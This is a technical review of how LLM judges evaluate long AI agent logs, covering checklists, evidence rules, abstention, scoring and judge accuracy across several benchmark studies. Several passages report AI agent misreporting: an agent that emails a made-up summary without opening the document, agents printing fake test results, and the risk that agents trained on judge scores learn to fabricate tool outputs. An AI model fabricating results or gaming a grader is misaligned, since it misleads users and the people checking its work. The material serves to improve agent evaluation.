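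This system doesn't suit prohibitions such as R6, which starts at 0 like every other requirement. If the judge marks R6 as satisfied in the first window because nobody has charged the company card yet, the mark is permanent and a later charge won't count. Waiting until the last window would force the judge to assess the whole run from eight steps. The same problem could affect *VitaBench*, which gives "user only eats vegetarian food" as an example of a requirement. An agent could order a vegetarian dish in one window, add a meat dish in another, and still pass because the first mark is permanent.

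A better evaluator would update the entries according to each requirement's time scope:

- **True at some point:** start at 0, change to 1 when it happens, and never change back.
- **Never true:** start at 1, change to 0 after a breach, and never change back.
- **True at the end:** replace the old value whenever the agent changes something relevant.

The notes would also include the facts behind the marks, such as "Ana has confirmation number 4471". They can still pass on an early mistake, much like the memory that Zhuge and colleagues removed, so the evaluator should store the step number with each fact. The judge can then check the original step if a later window seems to contradict the fact.

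### What the hotel run would cost

The table counts only the tokens from the hotel log (180,000 in all) and its summaries, not the instructions or the judge's output. It assumes summaries of 100 tokens per step and selections of eight full steps (12,000 tokens) per requirement.

| Method | Calculation | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log, one call for all six requirements | 180,000 | 180,000 |
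| Step summaries, then one call | 180,000 + 120 × 100 | 192,000 |
| Fifteen overlapping windows | 148 × 1,500 | 222,000 |
| Indexing pass, then selected evidence for each requirement | 180,000 + 6 × 12,000 | 252,000 |
| Whole log, one call per requirement | 6 × 180,000 | 1,080,000 |

Letting the judge search has no fixed cost, since that depends on how much it decides to read.

In the indexing pass, a model reads the log once and notes which steps bear on which requirements. Adding a seventh requirement takes 12,000 more tokens, compared with 180,000 for another call that reads the whole log. The indexing can also use a cheaper model than the verdicts do.

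*Prompt caching* can remove much of this difference. Some providers briefly store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less if the next request begins with exactly the same text. The evaluator must therefore put the log before the requirement in each prompt, and wait for the first call to store the log before sending the others. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, for example, the six whole-log calls would cost the same as 270,000 tokens at full price (180,000 + 5 × 18,000). This is close to the cost of selecting evidence, so the choice between the two methods should depend mainly on accuracy. The judge still has to find step 98 among 180,000 tokens, because caching doesn't shorten the log.

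When an agent acts through labeled tools, a program can do much of the selection. For the hotel run, it could list every tool call that books, changes, pays, sends or deletes something, along with the result. That gives steps 58, 71, 84, 97 and 98, about 7,500 tokens. If the booking records are complete, these steps are enough to decide every requirement except R4, which also needs the distance from step 31. To catch gaps in the program's list, the evaluator should have a judge read the whole logs of a random sample of passing runs.

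## Reaching a verdict on each requirement and on the task

After a judge has found the part of the log relevant to a requirement, it must decide what that evidence proves. At step 98 of the hotel run, a tool output lists the new rate as non-refundable. At step 120, the agent claims the booking is refundable. Without a rule for such conflicts, two judges can read the same steps and reach opposite verdicts.

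Hu and colleagues publish the full prompt of their judge, which assesses one requirement at a time. Qin and colleagues describe the rules for the judge in GCPC, which marks each item *yes*, *no* or *abstain*. The two sets of rules are similar, but GCPC's are stricter about what the agent says and more careful about missing evidence.

### What counts as evidence

GCPC's judge may rely only on tool outputs and file contents that appear in the log. The agent's own claims don't count, so the message at step 120 doesn't affect the verdict on R2.

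The prompt from Hu and colleagues tells the judge to reject a claim that appears only in the final message with nothing to support it, but it also lists the agent's messages among the primary evidence. If the agent had written at step 60 that it had checked the cancellation terms, the judge might have accepted the claim.

A tool output also proves only what the tool did or detected. In one run that Hu and colleagues describe, GPT 5.5 had to open a project document, summarize it and email the summary to a colleague. The agent never opened the document and instead emailed a made-up work plan, list of collaborators and deadline of 26 June. The email record proves that the message was sent, but its contents are still only the agent's claims. Similarly, the output "all tests passed" proves nothing if the agent wrote the command to print those words. Qin and colleagues warn that agents might learn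 to fabricate tool outputs if developers used GCPC's score as a training reward.

The judge must also check that it is looking at the right object. Another agent had to create five events in a shared web calendar and invite people to them. It created all five in the computer's local calendar, so nobody received an invitation, even though a screenshot of that calendar would suggest the agent had succeeded.

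The prompt from Hu and colleagues instructs the judge to accept the result when an agent reaches the required state by an unexpected route, even if the requirement names a particular application. This is sensible unless the user specified the route.

Under the same prompt, the judge must also report failure if a later step undid the required result, which gives the correct verdict on R2. But this rule is too broad for requirements that only need to be true at some point, so each requirement given to the judge needs to specify when it must be true.

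Each verdict should cite the steps behind it. A reviewer can check "R5: no, steps 71 and 98" in a minute, but would have to reread the log to check a bare "no". If the verdict depends on something that didn't happen, the judge should cite the range it searched, such as steps 99 to 120 for the absence of a second email. *DRACO* also uses citations to train agents, giving more credit to steps that the judge cites for passed items and less to steps it cites for failed ones.

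### When to abstain

GCPC's judge can abstain, while the one used by Hu and colleagues has to choose between success and failure.

Forcing a judge to pass or fail every requirement can produce many false fails. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on 396 requirements from personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and managing calendars. One judge, Archipelago, was given only the files that the agent had changed, which often don't show whether a message was sent. On average, it rejected about 80 of the 160 requirements that the agents had met and accepted only 6 of the 236 that they hadn't.

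The judge used by Hu and colleagues also erred only by being too strict. They compared it with human judges on 80 tasks, counting a task as passed if at least one of three runs met every item. The humans passed 20 tasks, and the judge passed 15 of those and no others (kappa = 0.818). The judge had no abstain option, which may have contributed to the five false fails, but the researchers don't analyze what caused them.

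A judge may start abstaining on items just because they are difficult, so it should have to name the missing evidence. An evaluator who reads "Abstain: no payment record for the changed booking" knows exactly what to look up, which they wouldn't know from "Abstain: unclear".

### Looking beyond the log

People also struggle to judge runs from the log alone. Qin and colleagues asked annotators to rate each run's progress out of 10 without telling them the official results. Runs that had passed the official tests averaged 8.86, and runs that had failed averaged 7.88. The decisive fault was often in a saved file that the log didn't show.

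If the missing fact is precise, a verifier is the best way to get it. For R6, a few lines of code could list every charge to the company card during the run. If the fact needs some interpretation, the judge can inspect the environment (the files, databases and applications the agent worked with).

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much such inspection helps. They collected 155 tasks and 516 runs involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For the last two groups, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, then gave the judge tools to examine it. For web research, the judge could search the web and open pages. These are the average F1 scores, out of 100:

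| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

A score of 59 is lower than the F1 of about 67 for successes that a judge would get by accepting every run in a set where half succeeded. The tools helped GPT-5 mini most with PowerPoint files, where its score rose by 31 points, and least with databases, where it rose by less than 2.

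Inspection doesn't always make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini did with them. Shi and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best judges without tools. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort but only 73.8 at high effort. Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of inspection did help, especially when the original limit was low.

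Most of these verdicts concern whole runs, so the gains may differ for single requirements. The researchers also removed office tasks whose final state varied when they repeated the actions. An evaluator can't replay the hotel run on a live website without making a second booking, so it would be better to inspect the user's real account right after the run, before anyone changes the booking again.

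The final state is most useful for requirements that must be met at the end. For R6, the judge needs a card statement that includes any charges the agent later reversed.

### Matching the check to the requirement

Dücker and colleagues studied which kind of access each requirement calls for, using investment-banking tasks in which agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and reports. They had a language model describe what a judge would have to do to check each item in an earlier version of the tasks' checklists, and used the descriptions to define nine *capabilities*. They kept these definitions fixed and had a model match them to the 2,464 items in the final checklists for 24 tasks. Two bankers independently judged each of these items, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels.

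The table shows the share of items that mainly need each capability and how often three judges were wrong. All three use Gemini 3 Flash, but AutoRubric reads the log, Archipelago reads text extracted from the changed files, and Gandalf works inside the agent's environment.

| What the judge must do | Share of items | AutoRubric errors | Archipelago errors | Gandalf errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure | 21.2% | 11.8% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
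| Assess visual presentation | 16.5% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| Compare a stated value with its source | 16.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Check that required parts are present | 13.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| Trace a value between two places | 9.2% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| Check labels and headings | 9.1% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Check disclosures and qualitative claims | 5.2% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
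| Check dates and sequence | 5.0% | 11.1% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Check accounting conventions | 4.6% | 16.2% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| All items | 100% | 11.1% | 10.3% | 9.2% |

Gandalf, which had access to the environment, made fewer mistakes overall than the judge that read only the log, but its lead was only about two percentage points. The judges also differ in other ways, so access may not explain that lead. In a separate test, removing Gandalf's tools for market and company data barely changed its F1 score, probably because the agent being judged had already saved much of that data in its files.

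The results were very different on the personal-assistant tasks, where Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of items, AutoRubric on 7.6% and Archipelago on 21.8%. When the important evidence is a message or a booking, a log with complete tool outputs is much more useful than a copy of the final files.

R1 and R3 mostly require the judge to compare a stated value with the request, which these judges do fairly well. R5 requires the judge to trace a confirmation number from Ana's email to the latest booking record. On the banking tasks, this kind of tracing was among the most error-prone checks for all three judges, so a person reviewing hotel verdicts should start with R5.

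A judge that works inside the environment could damage what it is assessing, for instance by canceling a booking while looking up its terms. Dücker and colleagues therefore give their judge, Gandalf, read-only access. It starts after the agent has finished, examines a temporary copy of the files, and can't use tools that alter the environment's data.

It can also assess many items in one session, so it doesn't have to open the same files repeatedly. On the banking tasks, its F1 score was 0.858 with 64 items per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with 4. Going from 16 items to 4 almost tripled the cost without improving the score. These results suggest that one session is enough for the six hotel requirements.

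### The hotel verdicts

Suppose the booking record at step 98 repeats the hotel, dates and price but doesn't name a payment card. A judge that follows the rules above should reach these verdicts:

| | Verdict | Steps | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: dates | Yes | 98 | The latest record covers the nights of 12 and 13 March |
| R2: refundable | No | 98 | The new rate is non-refundable |
| R3: price | Yes | 98 | The room costs €120 a night |
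| R4: distance | Yes | 31, 98 | The booking is still at the hotel 0.6 km from the station |
| R5: Ana's confirmation | No | 71, 98–120 | Ana has the old confirmation number, and no later email replaces it |
| R6: company card | Abstain | 52, 58, 97–98 | The agent chose the personal card for the first booking, but the log doesn't show which card paid for the change |

The agent used the personal card throughout, but the judge can't verify this. The site might have kept the card from step 52 or switched to a default card when the agent changed the rate. A judge that marked R6 as met would be right only by luck, because it would give the same verdict if the site had charged the company card.

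### From verdicts to a score

GCPC's score is the share of decided items that the agent met:

score = items marked yes / (items marked yes + items marked no)

For the hotel run, that is 3/5, or 0.60. GCPC also reports *evidence coverage*, the share of all items that the judge could decide, which is 5/6, or 0.83. If abstentions counted as failures, the score would be 3/6, or 0.50. If every item had to pass, the score would be 0, because the judge marked two items as unmet.

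The score is misleading without the coverage. If a judge marked one item as met and abstained on the other five, the score would be 1.00, but the coverage would be only 0.17.

Qin and colleagues rightly leave abstentions out of GCPC's scores instead of counting them as failures. Counting them as failures widened the gap between the average scores of officially successful and failed runs from 0.338 to 0.445. This looks like an improvement, but much of it may come from how GCPC uses the official result. If a run passes the benchmark's verifier, a program changes every item that the verifier covers to *yes*, including those on which the judge abstained. Failed runs keep their abstentions, so counting these as failures mainly lowers the scores of failed runs.

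The program also adds one item for the official result, marked *yes* for a pass and *no* for a failure. In one spreadsheet task, the log supported all nine items but the verifier rejected the saved file, so the extra item lowered the score from 9/9 to 9/10. If a verifier rejected the hotel run, its score would fall from 3/5 to 3/6. The item keeps a failed run from getting a perfect score, but it also makes the score look more accurate than the judge is, because the score now includes the correct answer. On its own, the item widened the score gap between successful and failed runs from 0.121 to 0.315.

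For a decision about the whole task, three outcomes are better than a fraction:

- The task **fails** if any requirement is unmet.
- The task **passes** if the judge has decided every requirement and all are met.
- The task is **undecided** if no requirement is unmet but the judge has abstained on at least one.

The hotel run fails whatever the answer to R6, so nobody needs to look up the card payment to reach a verdict. The user may still want to know about the payment. If a card statement shows that the answer to R6 is *yes*, the score becomes 4/6, or 0.67.

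GCPC has a similar measure, *Perfect*, but it gives a run full marks if no item is unmet, even if the judge abstained on some. Without the extra item for the official result, *Perfect* agreed with that result on only 66.4% of runs. A checklist based on a log is therefore weak evidence that the saved work is correct, even when no item is unmet.

Hu and colleagues instead give each item a weight and divide the weight of the met items by the total weight. If R2 had a weight of 3 and the other items a weight of 1, the five decided hotel items would score 3/7, or 0.43. *DRACO* subtracts the number of failed items from the number of passed items and divides by their sum, which gives (3 − 2)/5 = 0.20. This formula ranks runs in the same order as GCPC's but allows negative scores. *DRACO* also has a "not applicable" verdict for items that a run gave no reason to test. This differs from abstaining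 on the company-card rule, which clearly applies to the hotel run.

### When one failure counts several times

Suppose an agent never books a room or pays for anything. It fails R1 to R5 and meets R6, so its score is 1/6, or 0.17. The agent made one mistake, but it counts five times in the score because five requirements depend on a booking.

An evaluator could instead add an item for whether a booking exists and mark R1 to R5 as not applicable. The agent would then fail one item and pass one, for a score of 0.50, which is far too high for an agent that achieved nothing.

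A longer chain causes the same difficulty. If four items depend on one another in sequence and the first fails, all four fail under a strict rule, even if the agent did the last three correctly. This is one reason the DevAI scores fell so sharply when Zhuge and colleagues took prerequisites into account. For each item, the evaluator should record both the verdict on the item itself and whether an earlier item it depends on failed. The verdict helps a developer see what the agent can do, and the record of earlier failures shows which failures might disappear after a single repair.

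Two failures with the same cause aren't necessarily duplicates. In the hotel run, the rate change at step 97 caused both R2 and R5 to fail, but it left the user with two separate problems, so both should count.

### Testing the judge before relying on it

A judge can cite steps and give sensible reasons even when its verdict doesn't depend on them. To test whether verdicts depended on the evidence, Qin and colleagues took 218 items that GCPC's judge had marked as met and replaced the decisive evidence throughout the log with a plausible but wrong value. In the hotel run, an evaluator could change every mention of €120 to €190 and see whether the verdict on R3 changes from *yes* to *no*.

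The judge changed its verdict from *yes* to *no* in 73.5% of cases, and withdrew its *yes* in 78.1% when abstentions are included. It still accepted more than one item in five after the evidence had changed. Some of the altered logs may have contained other evidence for the item, but this result is too weak for a judge that decides whether an agent may spend money.

The evaluator should also try the opposite change. If step 98 described the rate as refundable, the verdict on R2 should become *yes*. If the evaluator removed the cancellation terms from the log, the judge should abstain. A judge that rejects anything unusual could do well on the first test and fail these two.

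Runs in which the agent did no real work provide another check on the judge. Qin and colleagues tried only four such runs, and all scored 0. The correct score isn't always 0, since an idle agent meets R6 in the hotel checklist, but a judge that gives an idle agent credit for requirements it didn't meet clearly has a problem.

Repeating the same assessment shows how much the verdicts vary by chance. GCPC's judge scored 116 runs three times, with a *Krippendorff's alpha* (a measure of agreement similar to kappa that also works with more than two sets of scores) of 0.905. A second sample of 60 tasks gave 0.937. When Qin and colleagues compared pairs of runs, they treated only changes of more than 0.10 as material. With five decided items, one changed verdict moves the score by 0.20, so a single inconsistent answer on a short checklist can exceed that threshold.

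A judge can give highly repeatable verdicts and still be wrong. For example, a judge that accepted every final message as true would give the hotel run the same wrong verdict each time.

Changing the judge model is a harder test. When Qin and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5, the rank correlation between the two judges' orderings of the runs was 0.615, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It rose to 0.916 when the scores included the official result, partly because both judges then received the same result from the verifier.

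With a correlation of 0.615, an agent's position in a close ranking could depend on which model judged it. An evaluator should use the same judge for every agent in a comparison and have people check a sample of its verdicts, including some where the two models disagree.

### When too many items remain undecided

Even if all these tests go well, the log may contain too little information. Qin and colleagues applied GCPC to one successful and one failed attempt at fixing each of 100 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The judge abstained on 42.1% of the items. It could compare scores for 74 of the 100 pairs, and in 58 of those, the successful and failed attempts scored the same.

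On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the method did much better. Of 69 comparable pairs, the successful run scored higher in 40, the failed run in 2, and 27 were tied. In one task, the agent had to build a software package and make it available from a server. The failed run got the package's name, version and contents right but never built the package or started the server, so it met four of the six items.

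A software fix is harder to assess this way because the log may show which lines the agent changed but not how the program behaves in cases the agent never tried. The checklists for these bugs were also very short. Reading more carefully can't supply the missing evidence, and a stronger judge might only guess more convincingly. If a trial produces this many abstentions and ties, the evaluator should run the software's tests instead of adjusting the judge's prompt.

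## How many failures each method catches

The hotel run failed, so a useful judge has to reject it. Few papers report how often their judge rejects failed runs. Most give kappa or accuracy, which combine false passes and false fails. DynSTEER reports discriminability, which doesn't count mistakes, and Zhuge and colleagues measured their judge's agreement with people on individual requirements rather than whole tasks.

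Two percentages make the methods easier to compare. *Failures caught* is the share of failed runs that the judge rejects, and *successes rejected* is the share of successful runs that it rejects by mistake. Both are needed, because a judge that rejects every run catches every failure. They can often be estimated from a paper's published figures. Most of the percentages and counts below are such estimates and don't appear in the original papers.

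### Taking away the checklist and the windows

The *VitaBench* team judged one agent's runs in four ways. The agent, GLM-4.5, had attempted tasks that combine several errands, such as booking a restaurant, ordering a delivery and buying a train ticket. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged the runs with or without the hand-written checklist, reading either windows of ten turns or the whole log. When it had windows but no checklist, the team gave it an external memory to carry information forward. The researchers compared all four sets of verdicts with human ones:

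| What the judge had | Runs it passed | Correct verdicts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist and windows | 20% | 95% | 0.828 |
| Checklist and whole log | 19% | 90% | 0.604 |
| Windows, no checklist | 91% | 22% | 0.018 |
| Whole log, no checklist | 82% | 32% | 0.067 |

Without a checklist, the judge accepted nearly everything, although most of the runs had failed.

The team doesn't report how many runs people labeled or how many of those had succeeded. There are 100 tasks of this type, and every figure in the first two columns is a whole percentage, so 100 runs is a reasonable guess. Suppose 15 of them succeeded. In the first row, the judge passed 20 runs and made five mistakes, which must then be five false passes and no false fails. Chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.71, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.71) / 0.29 = 0.828, exactly as published. The same assumption gives these estimates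 for all four rows:

| What the judge had | Failures caught (of 85) | Successes rejected (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist and windows | 80 | 0 |
| Checklist and whole log | 78 | 3 |
| Windows, no checklist | 8 | 1 |
| Whole log, no checklist | About 17 | 0 or 1 |

Some of these counts are probably off by a few runs, since the other three kappas fit 10 to 14 successes better than 15, but that is far too little to change the pattern. Giving the whole-log judge a checklist raised the number of failures it caught from about 17 to 78. Adding windows as well caught about two more failures and wrongly failed three fewer good runs. Windows without a checklist did worse than the whole log.

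The windows helped less than the rise in kappa from 0.604 to 0.828 suggests, because the rise comes from five verdicts in 100 and kappa reacts strongly to a few mistakes when successes are rare. Even if the windows corrected five verdicts and introduced no errors, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about once in 16 tries. The team attributes the gain to the model struggling to assess every item when it reads the full log. But the model's accuracy on single items was nearly the same with the full log (87.6%) as with windows (88.5%).

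The effect of the checklist is too large to be chance, but the experiment covers only one agent and a judge model from early 2025. The appendix also gives the prompt for the complete method but not for the judges without a checklist, and a poor prompt might explain some of their leniency.

The human labels may also have favored the checklist. The annotators probably used the same checklist as the judge, because the team needed human verdicts on single items to measure accuracy on them. A judge without the checklist had to guess which conditions the annotators would enforce. The main text also describes the kappa as agreement between raters, but the value it cites measures agreement between the judge and people, so it is unclear how well two people would agree on these runs.

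### Rejecting fewer good runs

A whole-log judge isn't always so lenient. Jang and colleagues collected human labels for 120 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted *Odysseys* tasks. They compared the labels with verdicts from WebJudge, which judges the whole log, and from a strict checklist, which passes a run only if the judge marks every item as met. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.508 for WebJudge and 0.849 for the checklist.

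They also published precision (the share of accepted runs that had succeeded), recall (the share of successful runs that the judge accepted) and accuracy. If these are *p*, *r* and *a*, the share of runs that succeeded is

s = (1 − a) / (r/p − 2r + 1)

and the share of failures caught is

1 − r × s × (1/p − 1) / (1 − s)

| | WebJudge | Every checklist item met |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.842 | 0.901 |
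| Recall | 0.696 | 0.970 |
| Accuracy | 0.752 | 0.926 |
| Failures caught (estimate) | 83% (43 of 52) | 87% (48 of 55) |
| Successes rejected (estimate) | 30% (21 of 69) | 3% (2 of 66) |

The checklist only reduced the number of missed failures from nine to seven. Nearly all of the improvement in kappa came from accepting good runs that WebJudge had rejected. In *VitaBench*, by contrast, adding a checklist made a judge that had accepted almost everything catch most failures. A checklist may mainly correct whichever bias the whole-log judge has, but two experiments are too few to be confident of that.

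The estimated counts add up to 121 runs instead of 120, and they imply 69 successes in one column and 66 in the other, so the two comparisons may have used slightly different labels.

The two judges differ in more than the checklist. WebJudge saw only some of the screenshots, while the checklist judge saw them all and assessed each item separately. A judge that sees only part of an 80-step run will often lack proof that the agent did everything, which could explain why WebJudge rejected so many good runs. As in *VitaBench*, people had rated the checklist items, and each run's label presumably came from those ratings.

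The results might be different for weaker agents. Jang and colleagues used both methods to score eight agents on all 200 tasks, though without human labels for the other seven. These are the success rates for five of them:

| Agent | WebJudge | Every checklist item met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 18.0% | 13.5% |
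| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.5% | 10.5% |

WebJudge was stricter than the checklist with the three strongest agents and more lenient with the other five. If the extra passes it gave the weak agents were mistakes, the checklist would catch more failures that WebJudge missed in their runs than it did in Opus's. The choice of method also decides whether GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 comes second.

### How mistakes on single items combine

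The judge in *Odysseys* caught about 81% of unmet items by the same formula, less than the 87% of failed runs it caught. The rate for runs can be higher because a failed run often has several unmet items, and the judge has to catch only one to reject the run. If it catches each unmet item with probability *c*, and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it misses a run with *m* unmet items is (1 − c)ᵐ.

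The hotel run has two unmet requirements, R2 (refundability) and R5 (Ana's confirmation). With *c* at 0.81, the judge would accept both 3.6% of the time (0.19²) if its mistakes were independent. They wouldn't be, because step 98 contains both the new cancellation terms and the new confirmation number, and a judge that overlooks this step could easily accept both requirements. The chance of a false pass would then be closer to 19%.

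False fails also add up across a run's items. The *Odysseys* judge rejected 4% of the items that the agent had met. If each run had six items and the judge's mistakes were independent, it would reject 22% of the successful runs (1 − 0.96⁶), but it rejected only about 3%. Most of its false fails therefore seem to have occurred in runs that had failed anyway, where they didn't change the verdict. The item figures may also cover more runs than the run figures do, because *Odysseys* mentions 1,225 item labels and 120 runs would have only about 730.

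The same effect helps explain why the *VitaBench* judge got 95% of runs right but only 88.5% of items. It also means a judge can reject a failed run for the wrong reason. This doesn't affect the pass rate, but a developer who relies on the judge's reason will try to fix the wrong problem.

### Splitting the question is not enough

A checklist splits one large question into several small ones and specifies what matters in the task. Qin and colleagues came closest to separating these effects. They gave the same judge model the same logs and changed only the scoring method. With the whole-log method, the judge gave one score from 0 to 10. Another method had it answer the same five questions for every task, while GCPC and TICK used lists written for each task.

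The researchers measured how well each method separated successes from failures (AUC, where 0.5 is chance level) and asked five annotators to compare and rate 96 runs from 12 tasks:

| Method | AUC | Agreement with human choices between two runs | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCPC | 0.689 | 73.0% | 0.382 |
| Whole-log score | 0.619 | 61.3% | 0.218 |
| TICK | 0.598 | 69.1% | 0.162 |
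| Five fixed questions | 0.613 | 56.9% | 0.132 |

The five fixed questions did no better than the single score on any measure. Splitting the judgment into parts therefore seems to add little unless the parts describe the task.

GCPC's advantage over the whole-log score is modest. In 100 randomly drawn pairs of runs, each with one success and one failure, GCPC would rank about 69 correctly and the whole-log score about 62. On runs that both methods scored, the difference in AUC was 0.056, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.118. The interval just includes zero, so Qin and colleagues are a little too confident in concluding that GCPC separates successes from failures more reliably. They also don't explain why the two AUCs in the table differ by 0.070 instead of 0.056.

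You can't calculate how many failures a method catches from its AUC, because that number depends on the score a run needs to pass. An evaluator can catch 90% of failures with either method by setting the passing score high enough. The better method would reject fewer good runs in doing so, but the study doesn't report how many each would reject.

The human comparison has a strength that the other two studies lack, because its annotators compared and rated the runs before they saw any checklist and so couldn't have taken their criteria from GCPC. But they agreed only moderately on how much progress each run had made (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.466), which limits how closely any method could match their ratings. The confidence intervals for the correlations also overlap (0.114 to 0.628 for GCPC and 0.067 to 0.390 for the whole-log score).

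TICK agreed with the annotators' choices much more often than the whole-log score did, but it was slightly worse at predicting the official result. This may be because TICK and the annotators had only the request and the log, while the official tests checked the saved files. GCPC's list writer had seen those tests.

### What a stronger model changes

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with WebJudge and with WebVoyager's evaluator, which has no checklist and reads the agent's final answer and the screenshots (by default, at most the last 30). They ran the two older judges first with their original models and then with GPT-5.2, the model that the Universal Verifier uses.

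There were two sets of web runs. The researchers' own annotators labeled 140 runs, and annotators managed by Browserbase, an outside company, labeled 106. These are the results for whether the agent achieved the user's goal:

| Judge | Internal set: failures caught | Internal set: successes rejected | Browserbase set: failures caught | Browserbase set: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 55% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
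| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% | 72% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 78% | 33% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 93% | 57% | 74% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% | 92% | 31% |

With GPT-5.2, both older judges caught many more failures but also rejected more good runs. WebJudge's kappa on the internal set fell from 0.44 to 0.33. The Universal Verifier, also using GPT-5.2, caught the most failures on both sets, with a kappa of 0.64 on the internal set and 0.58 on the other.

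The Browserbase results are the better guide to how the Universal Verifier would perform on new runs. The researchers repeatedly tested versions of it on the internal set while designing it, so they may have tuned it to those 140 runs. The published rates imply that the Browserbase set has 89 failures and 17 successes. The Universal Verifier accepted about seven of the failures, while WebVoyager and WebJudge, both using GPT-5.2, accepted 25 and 23. The differences in how many successes the methods rejected are much less certain, because with only 17 successes, rates of 18% and 31% amount to three runs and about five.

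These are good results, but the abstract's claim that false passes fell "to near zero" holds only for the internal set. Accepting one failed run in 12 is still a serious problem if an agent has access to a credit card.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the checklist. Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage over the older judges to how it selects screenshots, which is hard to reconcile with the credit they give better checklists elsewhere. Running all three judges on the same model doesn't settle the question.

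The human labels may also be unreliable. The Browserbase annotators saw the unscored checklist while they judged each run. They later saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning and changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes that they had missed, or they may have trusted a confident explanation too much. If they had missed real mistakes, some of the Universal Verifier's apparent false fails were correct.

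The error rates can also be used to correct an agent's success rate. If a judge accepts a share *q* of an agent's runs, the estimated true success rate is

(q − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

The WebVoyager benchmark's own evaluator put the agent Fara-7B's success rate at 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier put it at 37.9%. Correcting the 37.9% with the Universal Verifier's error rates from the internal set gives (0.379 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.32 − 0.01), or 55%. Using its error rates from the Browserbase set gives 49%. Both estimates assume that the verifier's error rates are the same on WebVoyager, which may not be true, but they suggest that neither published figure is close to the real one.

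### When a checklist rejects good work

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that a checklist method did worse than a simple judge. They collected 931 runs by four phone-operating agents, and two to four people labeled each run. There were 492 successes and 439 failures, enough to measure fairly precisely how often a judge passes failed runs and how often it rejects successful ones.

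One of the six methods they tested comes from A3, a benchmark of phone tasks. A model lists the sub-goals that the task requires, then looks for each one in a sliding window of screenshots. The researchers also built a simple judge that receives the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots in one request, and gives a whole-log verdict. They tried each method with five models. The share of failures caught is twice the published balanced accuracy minus the share of successes accepted:

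| Model | Sub-goals and windows: failures caught | Sub-goals and windows: successes rejected | Simple judge: failures caught | Simple judge: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 36% | 86% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 21% | 85% | 4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 85% | 20% | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 19% | 86% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78% | 18% | 78% | 8% |

The sub-goal method caught more failures than the simple judge with three of the five models, but it rejected more good runs with all five. Its overall accuracy was 78% to 84%, compared with the judge's 85% to 91%.

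The model wrote each list from the task instruction alone, and nobody corrected the lists, so they may have contained strict, unnecessary items like those in *RubricBench*. The windows may also have hidden some evidence. The sub-goal judge had another minor disadvantage, because its settings allowed more random variation in its answers than most other judges' settings did.

Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the simple judge almost always saw the whole run. The results are a good reason not to use an unchecked list for short phone tasks, but they don't show how a corrected list would perform on a log as long as the hotel run's.

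Wang and colleagues also looked at the runs that at least four of the five methods from earlier benchmarks misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 mistakes were false fails. With Qwen, 71 of 78 were false passes, and the most common causes were missing a constraint, such as "nearest" in a search for parking, and accepting incomplete work. A checklist should help most with a model that makes such false passes, provided the list includes the constraint, but it may only add reasons for an already strict model to reject good runs.

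Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose of the judging. When the researchers used judges to rank agents, balanced accuracy predicted how well a judge's ranking would match the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but precision alone didn't.

They also trained two agents, each with a different judge. Both judges were 88.8% accurate, but one gave fewer false passes. The agent trained with that judge completed 42.6% of the easier tasks at its best, compared with 39.9% for the other agent. The two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so this is only weak evidence that false passes do more harm in training than false failures.

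### Where the human labels came from

The checklist's advantage was largest in studies whose annotators had used the checklist themselves, as they did in *Odysseys* and the Browserbase set and probably did in *VitaBench*. When the labels came from official tests or from people who hadn't seen the checklist, it helped modestly (GCPC) or made the verdicts worse (the phone runs). Yehudai and colleagues compared their scores with benchmark results and also found that an overall score usually did better than a model-written checklist.

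The quality of the lists could explain some of this pattern. People wrote the *VitaBench* lists and checked the ones in *Odysseys*, while models wrote the lists for the phone runs and nobody corrected them. But the Universal Verifier also writes its own lists, and it agreed well with annotators who could see them. At least part of the reported advantage probably comes from the judge and the annotators applying the same list.

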